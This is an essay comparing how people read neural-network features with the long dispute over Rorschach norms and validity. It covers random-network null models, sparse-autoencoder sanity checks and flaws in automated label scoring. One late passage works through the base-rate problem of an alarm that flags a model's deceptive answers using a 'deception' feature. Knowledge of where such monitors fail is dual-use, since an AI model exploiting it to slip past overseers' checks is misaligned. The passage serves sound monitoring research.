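Costello (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, points out that people's expectations may be rational starting probabilities, in which case people may be right to use them when judging new data. The paper's main argument concerns another kind of illusory correlation, in which people have no prior expectations. In a 1976 experiment by Hamilton and Gifford, participants read about the behaviour of two invented groups, one twice as large as the other. The rate of bad behaviour was 31 per cent in both groups, but participants associated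 it more with the smaller one.

The rule of succession also gives a slightly higher estimate for the smaller group, because a small sample provides less evidence and so leaves the estimate nearer to one half. To that extent the participants were right. But the rule puts the two rates at 33 and 32 per cent, while the participants' answers implied 44 and 34. Costello explains the direction of the error better than its size, at least without further assumptions about noise in people's reasoning.

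The defence based on rational expectations also has limits. An expectation deserves weight if it came from evidence about the matter in question. If a unit seems to detect dog ears, the fact that the network's training data included more than 100 breeds of dog is such evidence. The similarity in meaning between "fast" and "impulsive" is not evidence about people's handwriting. King and Koehler's students were also told to judge only from the casebook, so however sensible their expectations were, the students were wrong about what it contained.

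A rational reader must also avoid counting an expectation twice. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a unit is four times as likely to detect curves as clocks, and that both kinds of unit would produce much the same top photographs in this dataset. After seeing 20 photographs of clocks, the reader should still put the probability of curves at 80 per cent, and a hundred more should not change this. A reader who becomes surer with every photograph, because each one contains a curve, has mistaken the expectation for new evidence. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a reading is correct, and Colin and colleagues found that people were most confident about the network whose features they described least consistently.

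Whether expectations help on balance depends on how often they are true. Suppose readers with no hint label 70 per cent of units correctly. With a hint, they are right about 90 per cent of the units for which the hint is true and 40 per cent of those for which it is false. If the hint is true for a share *q* of units, their accuracy is

0.9*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.5*q*.

This is higher than 0.7 only if *q* is above 0.6. The percentages are invented, but an experiment could measure all of them. Without such measurements, a defender and a critic of expert intuition can describe the same reader and reach opposite conclusions.

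### The experiment with network features

Nobody seems to have repeated the Chapmans' experiment with neural network features, so the evidence that expectation misleads people who label features is mostly indirect. The experiment would not be difficult to run.

In the closest copy of the experiment, participants would judge which features accompany which of a model's behaviours. Researchers would first say which pairings they expect. Many would probably expect a feature labelled "talk of lying" to be active when a model gives a false answer. Participants would then study a stack of cards, each listing the features supposedly active during one answer and two statements about that answer, for instance that it was false or that the model had refused a request. The experimenters would assign the statements so that no feature went with any behaviour more often than chance. If participants still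 reported that the lying feature accompanied false answers, they would be making the same mistake as the students who linked drawings of eyes with suspicion. People who study networks for a living should take part alongside beginners, to see whether they do better than Dowling and Graham's graduate students.

A second version would test labels. Participants would see snippets of text with a unit's activation next to each, and half of them would be told that an earlier reader had labeled the unit "law". For some units, the experimenters would shuffle the activations so they had no relation to the text. Other units would have a known function, which would match the hint in some cases and contradict it in others, as the real links did in King and Koehler's second experiment. The experimenters could use the shuffled units to measure how often people adopt a hinted label without evidence for it,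 and the other units to estimate whether hints do more good than harm. They could run the same test on a language model that writes labels, since it learned its word associations from text that people wrote.

Participants would need the option to answer that a feature represents nothing. Mata describes an experiment by Peterson (1980) in which people were better at recognising that two events were unrelated once they knew this was possible. The question in many labelling tasks is what a feature represents, which strongly implies that it represents something.

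If readers turn out to be biased, warning them might not be enough. Watts and colleagues report that telling people about hindsight bias, a related error, has done little to reduce it, but they knew of no similar research on illusory correlation. They cite a 2011 study in which illusory correlation shrank when people understood the conditions that produce it. Giving readers the counts may work better. In a 1965 experiment by Ward and Jenkins, people who saw the totals for all four cells in a table mostly judged the relation correctly, although simpler strategies would often have led to the same answers. People who first saw the cases one at a time did badly, even when they received the table afterwards. A reader who has already gone through 20 snippets about law may therefore be hard to correct, so showing the other three cells from the start would be safer.

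## Comparison groups: norms for people, untrained networks for models

All four cells of the table together show whether a unit's firing is associated with talk of law, but not how often the same method would produce an equally good label for a unit that had learned nothing. Psychologists use norms to address this kind of problem. People who study networks can use a null model, such as an untrained network, which they know lacks what they are looking for.

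How strongly a Rorschach response suggests a trait depends on how common the response is in the comparison group. Exner's system treats seeing a reflection, such as a parrot looking in a mirror, as a sign of narcissism. In his norms, 7 per cent of ordinary adults see at least one reflection. Suppose that one client in ten is narcissistic and that half of the narcissistic clients see a reflection. If 7 per cent of the other clients also see one, a client who does so has a 44 per cent chance of being narcissistic. If 29 per cent of the others see one, the chance is only 16 per cent, even though the client's answer and its score are the same.

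### Ordinary adults who looked disturbed

The 29 per cent figure comes from a 1999 study by Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian, who tested 123 Californian adults who were not psychiatric patients. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that about one in six of them scored in the pathological range on the Schizophrenia Index. Many other scores differed from Exner's norms, nearly always in ways that made the adults look maladjusted.

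Wood and three colleagues then pooled 32 other studies of non-patient adults and found much the same. The samples included students, police officers and psychoanalysts, so one unusual group could not explain the result. The team concluded that the norms for many scores were wrong and that using them in clinics or courts could harm people.

A score can distinguish patients from each other even if its norms are flawed. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a review in which the Schizophrenia Index effectively separated psychotic from non-psychotic patients, but they thought its norms often produced too many false alarms, especially with children.

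Meyer (2001), in *Evidence to Correct Misperceptions About Rorschach Norms*, defended Exner by arguing that his sample was healthier than the general population by design. Nobody in it had a history of mental health treatment, and Exner had recruited 94 per cent of the sample through their jobs or social organisations. At least five of the 32 pooled samples, however, included current or former psychiatric patients. Meyer also pointed out that about 48 per cent of a representative American sample would have had a diagnosable disorder at some time in their lives, so a valid test should find more problems in such a sample than in Exner's.

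The scoring rules had changed as well. Meyer compared about 1,750 answers that appeared in both the 1974 and 1995 tables for judging how well an object fits the blot. Only about half of the answers that counted as good fits in 1974 still did in 1995. This helps explain why clinical samples from around 1980 had better average scores for fit (.64) than Shaffer's non-patients (.51).

Meyer then looked at 2,125 people in nine countries who had been tested outside clinics. Across 69 scores, their results were on average about 0.4 standard deviations less healthy than those of Exner's non-patients. He considered this a modest difference and concluded that the norms did not make people look ill.

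His figures don't support that conclusion very well. Those 2,125 people scored about the same, on average, as Exner's sample of outpatients starting therapy. An average over 69 scores can also hide large errors in a few of them, and the largest differences were in the scores for fit. The new scoring tables may explain how the norms became misleading, but an examiner who used those tables with the old norms would still have reached the wrong conclusion.

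Wood and Nezworski (2001), in *Problems with the Norms of the Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, reported that three commentaries agreed the pooled studies had uncovered serious problems, while Exner and Meyer disagreed. A review article, *The Best and the Worst of Us?*, called the critique compelling.

The critics largely won the argument over norms. Mihura and Meyer write that Exner and members of his research council at first thought the criticism was mostly mistaken. Their own research then showed that the norms were substantially off for many important scores, including those used to assess psychosis. Researchers published new international norms in 2007, and R-PAS adopted them with some modifications.

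### Longer records, higher scores

Even accurate norms can mislead if people differ in how many answers they give. Psychologists call this number *R*, and Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a "problem of *R*" that commentators had noticed for more than half a century. A person who gives 28 answers has twice as many chances to mention something morbid or aggressive as a person who gives 14.

Suppose that each answer has a 2 per cent chance of containing a reflection, whoever gives it. The chance of at least one reflection in the whole record is then

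1 − 0.98^*R*.

The chance of showing at least one "sign of narcissism" is 25 per cent for a person who gives 14 answers and 43 per cent for a person who gives 28, although we have assumed that the two are equally narcissistic.

The effect in real data was large. In a 1993 study of psychiatric patients, Meyer found that the number of answers (*R*) correlated with several of the Comprehensive System's indexes, from .25 for the index of suicide risk to .60 for the index of hypervigilance. He had earlier estimated that about 70 per cent of the variation that Rorschach scores had in common was due to the number of answers. People with more education or higher intelligence scores tend to give more answers, so they could look more disturbed for reasons unrelated to their mental health.

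Meyer later used the same point against the pooled studies. Across their samples, *R* correlated at .65 to .90 with seven of the disputed scores. In one sample, 44 per cent of participants had prior Rorschach training, and the average record contained 39 answers. In another, the researchers had deleted about half of each person's answers, leaving an average of 15. Comparing either sample with Exner's norms would partly compare record lengths.

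In the 1960s, Wayne Holtzman and his colleagues tried to solve the problem with a new test in which people gave exactly one answer to each of 45 inkblots. Clinicians mostly ignored it. Meyer proposed keeping Rorschach's ten cards and asking for two answers to each, but that proposal also attracted little interest. One journal editor objected that limiting the number of answers would require new norms and new studies of reliability and validity. R-PAS later restricted the number of answers to each card despite these requirements, and Mihura and Meyer report that the total now varies much less.

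### Heat maps from random weights

An untrained network serves as a comparison group, much as non-patients do, though it lacks more than they do. Non-patients have personalities but presumably not the disorder the test is meant to detect. An untrained network has the same layers and connections as the trained one, but its weights are random, so any pattern in it must come from the network's design or the data.

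Researchers applied this idea to saliency maps before they applied it to labels for features. Let *f*(*x*) be the score that a network gives to its chosen category for image *x*. The simplest saliency map gives pixel *i* the brightness

*M*(*i*) = | ∂*f* / ∂*x*(*i*) |,

which is the size of the gradient for that pixel. A common variant multiplies the gradient, without removing its sign, by the pixel's own value:

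*M*(*i*) = *x*(*i*) × ∂*f* / ∂*x*(*i*).

Suppose the picture is a white digit on a black background, with black pixels equal to zero. The second map is then zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the weights are. Even a network with random weights would produce the outline of a 7, so someone who sees that outline on the map can't conclude from it that the network has detected the 7.

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested this concern in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and compared the new maps with the originals. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it moves back through the network, changed very little. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the network.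 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this result among many cases in which a method gave plausible explanations of random networks.

Yona and Greenfeld objected in 2021, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that the choice of task could explain some of the results. If the image is a white digit on a blank background, for example, a trained network and a random one may both depend mainly on the digit's pixels, and accurate maps of the two would look alike. The test is fair only if the networks use different parts of the image.

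Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is accurate. A program that scrambled the network's weights and printed the result as a heat map would pass easily, because its maps would change whenever the weights did. So the test can identify some bad methods, at least when the task is suitable, but it can't show that a method is good.

### Labels for a network that had learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of automatic labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They tested models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released the weights from before training.

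They compared five versions of each model. The first two were the trained model and the same model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word). The last version, a control, kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so two occurrences of "court" in the same sentence would have unrelated embeddings.

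For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activity and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A Llama language model with 70 billion parameters wrote a label for each feature based on text that activated it. They then scored each label by a method called fuzzing. The Llama model received the label and some passages in which special characters marked certain tokens. The marked tokens had activated the feature in some passages but not in others, and the Llama model had to identify the passages with correct markings.

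The score was the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that the reader rates a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives .5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the randomised ones overlapped across the layers. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in smaller models, such as the one with 70 million parameters. The control scored close to chance.

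The control shows that the reader was not simply accepting any label. Labels failed when there was no stable relation between tokens and activations, but the labels for the randomised networks often predicted correctly where a feature would be active. In this respect, the Llama model did better than the Chapmans' students, who reported links that were absent from the material. Still, a good label does not show that training produced the feature.

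### What survives random weights

Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why random networks do so well. The first is that the text already has structure, which random weights largely preserve. Suppose that an embedding *x* is a combination of a few items from a large set, so that *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the items and most entries of *z* are zero. If a layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W*, the result is

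*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The multiplication changes the directions from *D* to *WD* but leaves the list *z* the same, so a sparse autoencoder may still recover a feature for "court" afterward. Real networks contain steps that are not simple multiplications, but small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen there too.

The second possible reason is that random networks make their inputs look sparser, or even create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed random numbers through a small untrained network, autoencoders needed only slightly more activity to rebuild the output than they did when the input was structured data. The researchers found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in language models.

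They also found a difference that the fuzzing scores had missed. For each feature, take the passages that activate it most, and let *p*(*i*) be the share of its total activation that falls on token *i*. The entropy of the feature is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*).

A feature active only on "court" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

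In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their features remained tied to one token or a few. But high entropy doesn't show that a feature is abstract. The control also had high entropy, because its features had no consistent relation to any token.

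In other cases, a random network is easy to tell from a trained one. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and others in which automatic scores clearly separated trained single-layer language models from random ones. They also cite a study by Karvonen and others of models trained on chess games, where sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest this is because useful ideas in chess correspond less neatly to rare items in the input than ideas in language do. A word such as "serendipitous" appears rarely and has a fairly specific meaning, while a knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces.

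The fourth premise of the critique, that meaningful readings arise where there is nothing to find, is only partly right about untrained language models. Readers can find something in these models, namely the words in the text. But a meaningful reading is still a poor reason to think that the reader has discovered what the model learned.

### Single words and the problem of *R*

The single-word effect resembles the problem of *R*: in both, something simple strongly influences a score that people would like to interpret in a more interesting way. A high hypervigilance score may partly reflect how many answers a person gave, and a high average score for labels may partly reflect how many features respond to single words.

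An invented example shows how this could hide a large difference between networks. Suppose that labels for single-word features always score .90. In a trained network, 40 per cent of the features are single-word, and the rest are more abstract, with labels that score .77. In an untrained network, 80 per cent are single-word, and the rest have no discernible meaning, with labels that score .50. Both networks average .82. The trained network may even score lower if its abstract features are hard to describe in a short phrase.

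Researchers could similarly hold the simple factor steady. R-PAS reduces differences in the number of answers, and researchers could compare features with similar entropy. They could also make the scoring harder by choosing passages that all contain the same word but only some of which activate the feature. A label such as "court" would then not distinguish between the passages, but "court in the legal sense" might still predict which ones activate the feature.

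The comparison is imperfect because Meyer regarded the variation due to *R* as error, whereas a trained model has to represent individual words to use them. A single-word feature can have an accurate label and play a role in the model's computation, but it isn't evidence that the model represents anything more sophisticated.

### A partly random dictionary

Researchers can also make a comparison group by keeping the language model trained and randomising part of the autoencoder, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether an autoencoder with largely arbitrary features would score as well as one that had learned its features freely.

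An autoencoder's encoder computes how active each feature is for a given input, and its decoder contains the directions that the autoencoder adds together to rebuild the model's activity. Korznikov and colleagues made three restricted versions. The first had random decoder directions that could not change. The second had decoder directions that started at random and could change only a limited amount. The third had random encoder directions that could not change, so training could adjust only the decoder and the thresholds at which features became active.

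Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, and autoencoders with 73,728 features. To test labels, they chose 200 active features from each autoencoder, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the label to predict whether the feature would be active in each of 100 other passages. Half of these activated the feature, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

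The headline result is an accuracy of .87 for the restricted autoencoders and .90 for the fully trained ones. This looks like a serious problem for the method, because a score of .90 seems to mean little if features with random directions can reach .87. (Scores for causal editing, which checks whether changing features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, were also close, at .73 and .72.)

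But the close match on labels came from the second version, whose directions could still change. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least .8 with its random starting point. That sounds strict, but it allows a direction of the form

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*,

where *r* is the random starting direction and *u* is any direction at right angles to it, with both of length 1. Training can choose *u*. The resulting direction has a similarity of .6 with the learned part, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about .02 in size. The features therefore had plenty of room to learn.

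Using a random decoder as a null model for labels has another problem. A label describes the inputs that activate a feature, and the encoder determines which inputs those are. In the first two versions, training could change the encoder freely, so it is not very surprising that their features had describable patterns of activity.

The frozen encoder provides a better test, and its labels did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above .7. That is still a substantial share for features with untrained directions, and it suggests that a researcher could find some convincing labels by looking along random directions in a trained model. The model's own learning may have contributed to these patterns, since the model was trained and only part of the autoencoder was random.

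Some of the other measures also depended strongly on which part was random. At one level of sparsity, a fully trained autoencoder accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, the version with limited changes for 79 per cent, and the two strictly frozen versions for only about 60 per cent. On causal editing, the frozen decoder scored between .57 and .62 and the frozen encoder .63, compared with about .72 for full training.

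On one measure, even the strictly frozen versions came closer to the fully trained autoencoder. Researchers chose the single feature that best indicated a concept, such as positive sentiment or a programming language, and tested how well it classified new text. At one sparsity setting, the frozen decoder and the fully trained autoencoder both scored .70, and the frozen encoder scored .65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will fit a concept by chance. Such matches become more likely as the number of features grows, just as a supposedly rare sign is more likely to appear in a longer Rorschach record.

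Korznikov and colleagues seem right to present these results as a criticism of current evaluations without rejecting sparse autoencoders altogether. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and those that reconstructed the data well often recovered the features poorly. For labels from real models, however, the frozen versions are the more useful comparison group.

### Language models as readers

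In both sets of experiments, language models wrote the labels and judged the examples. The results therefore show that certain automatic scores are poor at separating learned features from other ones, but not that a person would make the same mistake.

Someone who reads through a hundred features and finds that nearly all of them respond to one word would probably suspect that the network was not doing anything complicated. The fuzzing score gives no sign of this, because it does not distinguish an accurate label for "court" from an accurate label for an abstract idea.

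A person might also do worse, because a reader who expects every feature to mean something may see a theme in passages that have none. Automatic scoring catches a label based on such a theme afterwards, but a reader who looks only at the top examples may never discover the error. In the control condition, labels failed to predict activations, but the score does not show whether anyone would have found them convincing before testing them.

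Researchers could study this by giving people Borowski and colleagues' two-photograph task with images from a trained InceptionV1 and from an untrained copy. People would probably score above 50 per cent even on the untrained copy, because random weights can still make units respond to particular colours or patterns of contrast. If participants also had to write a label or answer "no clear meaning", researchers would learn how often people find convincing labels for units that have learned nothing. Researchers need that rate to work out how much a convincing label should raise the odds that a unit has a learned function.

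### Testing against many random networks

A single untrained network might be unusual, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing a result with results from many. A researcher chooses a measure of how well an explanation fits, calculates it for the trained network, and then repeats the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks. If *K* of those do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

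*p* = (1 + *K*) / (*B* + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about .04. If none of 20 random networks match, *p* is 1/21, or about .048. This is the smallest value possible with 20 networks, so a researcher who wants stronger evidence needs more of them.

The paper tries the test on probes, which are simple models trained to predict some fact from a network's activity. One set of probes used BERT's activity to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. In a second task, identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies.

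The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the individual words and remains after passing through layers with random weights, as it did in the experiments by Heap and colleagues. The comparison measures what the trained layers add.

A third experiment shows why the choice of null model matters. The researchers used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For comparison, they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. By the final layers, the trained model did clearly better than the randomised ones. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, they could not have separated the geography already in the embeddings from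 what the later layers added.

Meyer's argument with the critics of Exner's norms depended on a similar choice of comparison group. Comparing someone with exceptionally healthy people answers a different question from comparing them with a representative sample, and neither is wrong as long as the examiner knows which group the norms describe. The Dead Salmons paper likewise suggests several null models, including partly trained networks and networks in which only one block of layers is random, and recommends that researchers report which they used.

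The test would be harder to apply to thousands of feature labels. At the usual threshold of .05, about 50 out of 1,000 meaningless features could still pass. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of features. For 1,000 features that gives .00005, which would take at least 19,999 random networks to reach. Testing a summary of all the features, such as the share of high-entropy features with accurate labels, would be more practical, and a few dozen networks could be enough. But a good result for the whole set would not show which individual labels to believe. A null model also would not settle which explanation is right when several fit the trained network equally well.

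## Whether a label predicts what the unit does

If the labels "clock detector" and "curve detector" both fit the photographs a reader has seen, the reader can choose between them by testing which one predicts the unit's response to new photographs. Critics of the Rorschach asked for the same kind of evidence. If a score is supposed to reveal disordered thinking, people with high scores should also show disordered thinking outside the test.

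### An average of about .30

By 2000, several teams had pooled published studies of the Rorschach. They mixed many scores with many criteria and mostly arrived at an average correlation of about .30. If score and criterion jointly follow a bell curve, the chance that someone in the top half on one is also in the top half on the other is

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π.

For a correlation of .30 this is 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the score were useless.

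Defenders of the test consider such figures normal. De Ruiter and colleagues cite a review in which the Rorschach and similar tests averaged .33, self-report personality questionnaires .24, and medical tests .36. Critics preferred to compare the Rorschach with one questionnaire, the MMPI. *The Validity of the Rorschach and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory* reanalysed the most widely cited of the pooled studies. Where researchers had tested a link they expected, the MMPI explained 23 to 30 per cent of the variance (correlations of .48 to .55) and the Rorschach 8 to 13 per cent (.28 to .36). The two sides therefore report similar averages for the Rorschach and disagree mainly about how well the questionnaires perform.

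The average doesn't much help a clinician, who has to interpret particular scores. Ten scores that each correlate at .30 with their criteria have the same average as five that correlate at .60 and five that correlate at zero. Irving Weiner, a proponent of the test, warned in 1996 that averaging could hide more than it showed.

### Sixty-five scores, one at a time

In *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013), Mihura and colleagues examined the 65 main scores of the Comprehensive System separately. They distinguished external criteria, such as psychiatric diagnoses and observers' ratings, from what people reported about themselves. The average correlation was .27 with external criteria and .08 with self-reports. They then graded each score by its results with external criteria:

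| Support | Scores | Typical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 13 | Average correlation of at least .33 |
| Good | 17 | At least .21 |
| Modest | 10 | .15 to .20, or higher but less secure |
| Little or none | 13 | Below .15, insecure or not significant |
| No relevant studies | 12 | |

The grades also depended on a "fail-safe number", an estimate of how many unseen studies with null results it would take to cancel a finding. An excellent grade required a fail-safe number above 50.

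The scores with the strongest support mostly concerned thinking and perception. The scores with the weakest support tended to be very rare or to belong to newer scales, such as the Egocentricity Index. Two critics, Nezworski and Wood, had concluded in 1995 that this index was probably unrelated to self-esteem, so the defenders' review came close to the critics' view on this index.

The low correlation between Rorschach scores and self-reports is harder to interpret. Proponents say that the test shows how people behave, which may differ from how they describe themselves. Critics reply that this reasoning could excuse almost any negative result, and that many researchers had expected the two measures to agree before seeing the low correlation. The proponents' explanation is plausible, but only convincing if researchers say in advance which criterion a score should predict.

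### What the critics accepted

Wood and four other critics responded in *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015). They agreed that compelling evidence linked four groups of cognitive scores to cognitive impairment and thought disorder, and endorsed some practical uses of these scores. They also dropped their call for a general moratorium on the test. But they suspected that publication bias had inflated the results for four other scores.

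Publication bias can make a weak score look good without anyone falsifying data. Suppose a score's true correlation with its criterion is .10, and many teams each test it on 50 people. At that sample size, a correlation has to reach about .28 to be statistically significant. Only about one team in ten will find a significant positive correlation, and those teams' results will average about .34. If journals publish only those results, even a careful reviewer will conclude that the correlation is about .34.

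Wood and colleagues looked for the missing studies in unpublished dissertations, where students usually have to report their results whether or not they are significant. Adding the dissertations lowered the correlations for the four scores.

Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*, objected that the critics had made errors in their data, omitted studies and not checked whether two people would code the dissertations the same way. They also said many of the dissertations were poor in quality, and cited their own analyses, which had found no publication bias.

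Selective publication by journals would explain the lower correlations in dissertations, but so would poor measurement in the dissertations, since random errors weaken correlations. The comparison therefore can't show whether journals were selective unless the two groups of studies are of similar quality. New studies that publish their designs and predictions before collecting data would be better evidence. For now, both sides accept some of the cognitive scores and neither offers much defense of the 13 lowest-ranked scores, but they disagree about the scores in between.

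### A good sign and a rare condition

Even a well-supported score can be wrong about most of the people it identifies. Suppose a sign appears in 80 per cent of people with a condition (its sensitivity) and is absent in 90 per cent of people without it (its specificity). The sign then appears in 10 per cent of people without the condition, so it is eight times as common among people who have it, and seeing it multiplies the odds of the condition by eight.

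If half of the people tested have the condition, the odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1 and the sign is right 89 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent have it, the odds rise from 1:99 to 8:99 and the sign is right only about 7 per cent of the time. The same test is right less often in the second case because there are far more healthy people to produce false alarms.

Studies often include a much higher proportion of cases than a clinic would see. *The Rorschach suicide constellation*, by Fowler, Piers and colleagues, compared the Comprehensive System's index of suicide risk with the hospital records of 104 patients, 30 of whom had committed near-lethal acts of self-harm. In a group like that, our invented sign would be right 76 per cent of the time. A psychologist who expected the same success among ordinary outpatients would badly overestimate the danger most of them were in.

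The same calculation applies to an alarm built on a network feature. Suppose researchers have labelled a feature "deception", and a company flags every answer during which the feature is strongly active. If this alarm has the same sensitivity and specificity as the sign above, and one answer in a thousand is deceptive, then among a million answers it will catch 800 of the 1,000 deceptive ones. It will also flag 99,900 honest ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its warnings will be correct.

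At the same sensitivity, half of the warnings would be correct only if the alarm flagged no more than 800 of the 999,000 honest answers, which is a specificity of 99.92 per cent. The company could reach that specificity by raising the activation threshold, but the alarm would probably miss more deceptive answers.

A feature that responds to text about lying may be active while a model summarises a spy novel or explains the law on fraud. "Deception" would be a reasonable description of that text, but the company wants to know whether the model is deceiving someone, so these activations would be false alarms. A test set made up half of obvious lies and half of recipes would not show whether the feature responds to deception itself or to any text about it.

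### Three ways to score a label

Researchers usually score a label by giving it to a second reader, nearly always a language model, and having that reader predict the feature's behavior. In simulation, the reader predicts the feature's activation on every token of a text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In detection, the reader predicts only whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used on their untrained networks, the reader judges whether the tokens marked in a passage fit the label.

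Simulation requires the most detailed predictions and takes the most work. Its score is a correlation, which ignores scale, so a reader whose predictions are all ten times too high gets a perfect score. Detection takes less work but doesn't show which word matters. If every passage containing "court" is about law, the labels "law" and "court" will score the same. Fuzzing tests individual words, but it marks the words to judge, so the reader never has to find the active words in unmarked text.

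All three scores also depend on which examples the test uses. The invented unit's strongest firings all concerned law, but law accounted for only 20 per cent of its firings overall. In a detection test where half of the passages activate the unit, a reader who says "yes" to every passage about law will be right 99.5 per cent of the time if the activating passages come from the top of the unit's range. If they are a random sample of its firings, the same reader with the same label will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), how researchers set up such tests accounts for most of the variance in the scores.

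Some errors are hard to find with random examples. *C²R* describes a feature for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short" and "small", because features for those particular words have taken over its role. Training encourages this by penalizing total activation. Suppose that rebuilding the model's activity for "short" takes a general S component of strength 3 and, at right angles to it, a component of strength 4 for the word itself. Two separate features would have a total activation of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single feature pointing in the combined direction would have an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The label "starts with S" then fits everything that activates the general feature but fails on particular words that nobody would have guessed.

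The tests in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are better designed to catch such failures. They take examples from every quarter of a feature's activation range and include harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction is active. "Short" could well appear among them. Two language models from different developers each write labels and test the other's, which reduces the risk that a model will do well only because it recognises its own phrasing.

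### Passing the test without reading the label

Bills and colleagues made simulation well known in 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an OpenAI project. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL, and a simulator predicted activations from the labels. The same year, Huang and colleagues showed in *Rigorously assessing natural language explanations of neurons* that a label can have a high simulation score and still fail to describe the neuron's effects.

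Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic problem. In a sample of 400 of the OpenAI neurons, the published simulator's predictions had an average correlation of .160 with the real activations. OpenAI's files list each neuron's top-activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five passages, without using the label or the text, scored .227.

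This can happen, for example, with ten passages of 20 tokens each. In each of the first five passages, one token has an activation of 20, and all other tokens in the ten passages have an activation of zero. The rule predicts 1 for all 100 tokens in the first five passages and 0 for the rest. It wrongly predicts activation for 95 of those 100 tokens, but its correlation with the true activations is still .16, as high as the simulator's average.

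Fuzzing had a similar flaw on Neuronpedia, a website that stores features with their labels and test results. Most of the activating examples there were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth token. Chen tried answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked. For 500 features of GPT-2 small, this rule scored .979 on a scale where guessing gives .5, while the language models that had read the labels scored .838.

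Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the program had placed the marks in the negative examples at random, the rule would have scored .880, and its advantage would no longer be statistically clear. But a second rule, which counts the marks regardless of their position, scored .969.

The language models may not have exploited any of this, since they seldom made the same mistake in the few cases where the ninth-token rule was wrong. The results therefore don't show that the labels were bad, but a good score on such a test is weak evidence for them. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a label only if it beats the score of every rule that ignores the label, and falls to the level of the best such rule or below when the labels are shuffled among features.

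Some labels do meet this standard. Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points, so that position no longer gave anything away, and had a commercial model predict the activations of 49 features. The average correlation was .331 with the real labels and .013 with shuffled ones. A smaller open model scored .194 and .019. These labels clearly say something true about when the features fire, though they leave most of the variation unexplained. (The resemblance to the Rorschach's .27 is a coincidence, since one figure concerns differences between tokens and the other differences between people.)

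### Labels that language models revise

A language model may write a better label if it can test its first attempt. *From Input to Output* describes an agent that proposes a label, collects evidence and revises the label for up to ten rounds. To score the label, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some closely related ones that should not. If *A* is the share of the first group that activates the feature and *B* the share of the second group that leaves it silent, the input score is

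2*AB* / (*A* + *B*).

A label that is too broad scores low on this measure. If it predicts every activation (*A* = 1) but the feature stays inactive on only 20 per cent of the related prompts, the simple average is .60 and the input score is .33.

On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, the revised labels scored 91 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for an earlier agent. Labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples had scored 82 per cent before revision. These scores are good but probably somewhat too high, because the agent could keep the best of several attempts and prompts written to illustrate a label are likely to be clearer than ordinary text.

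There is less evidence of this kind about labels that people write. Cammarata ran one such test by sorting images for unit 379, but the people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments chose between photographs without having to write a label. For a fair comparison, researchers would have people and language models label the same randomly chosen features, then score both sets of labels on the same ordinary text.

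### What the feature does next

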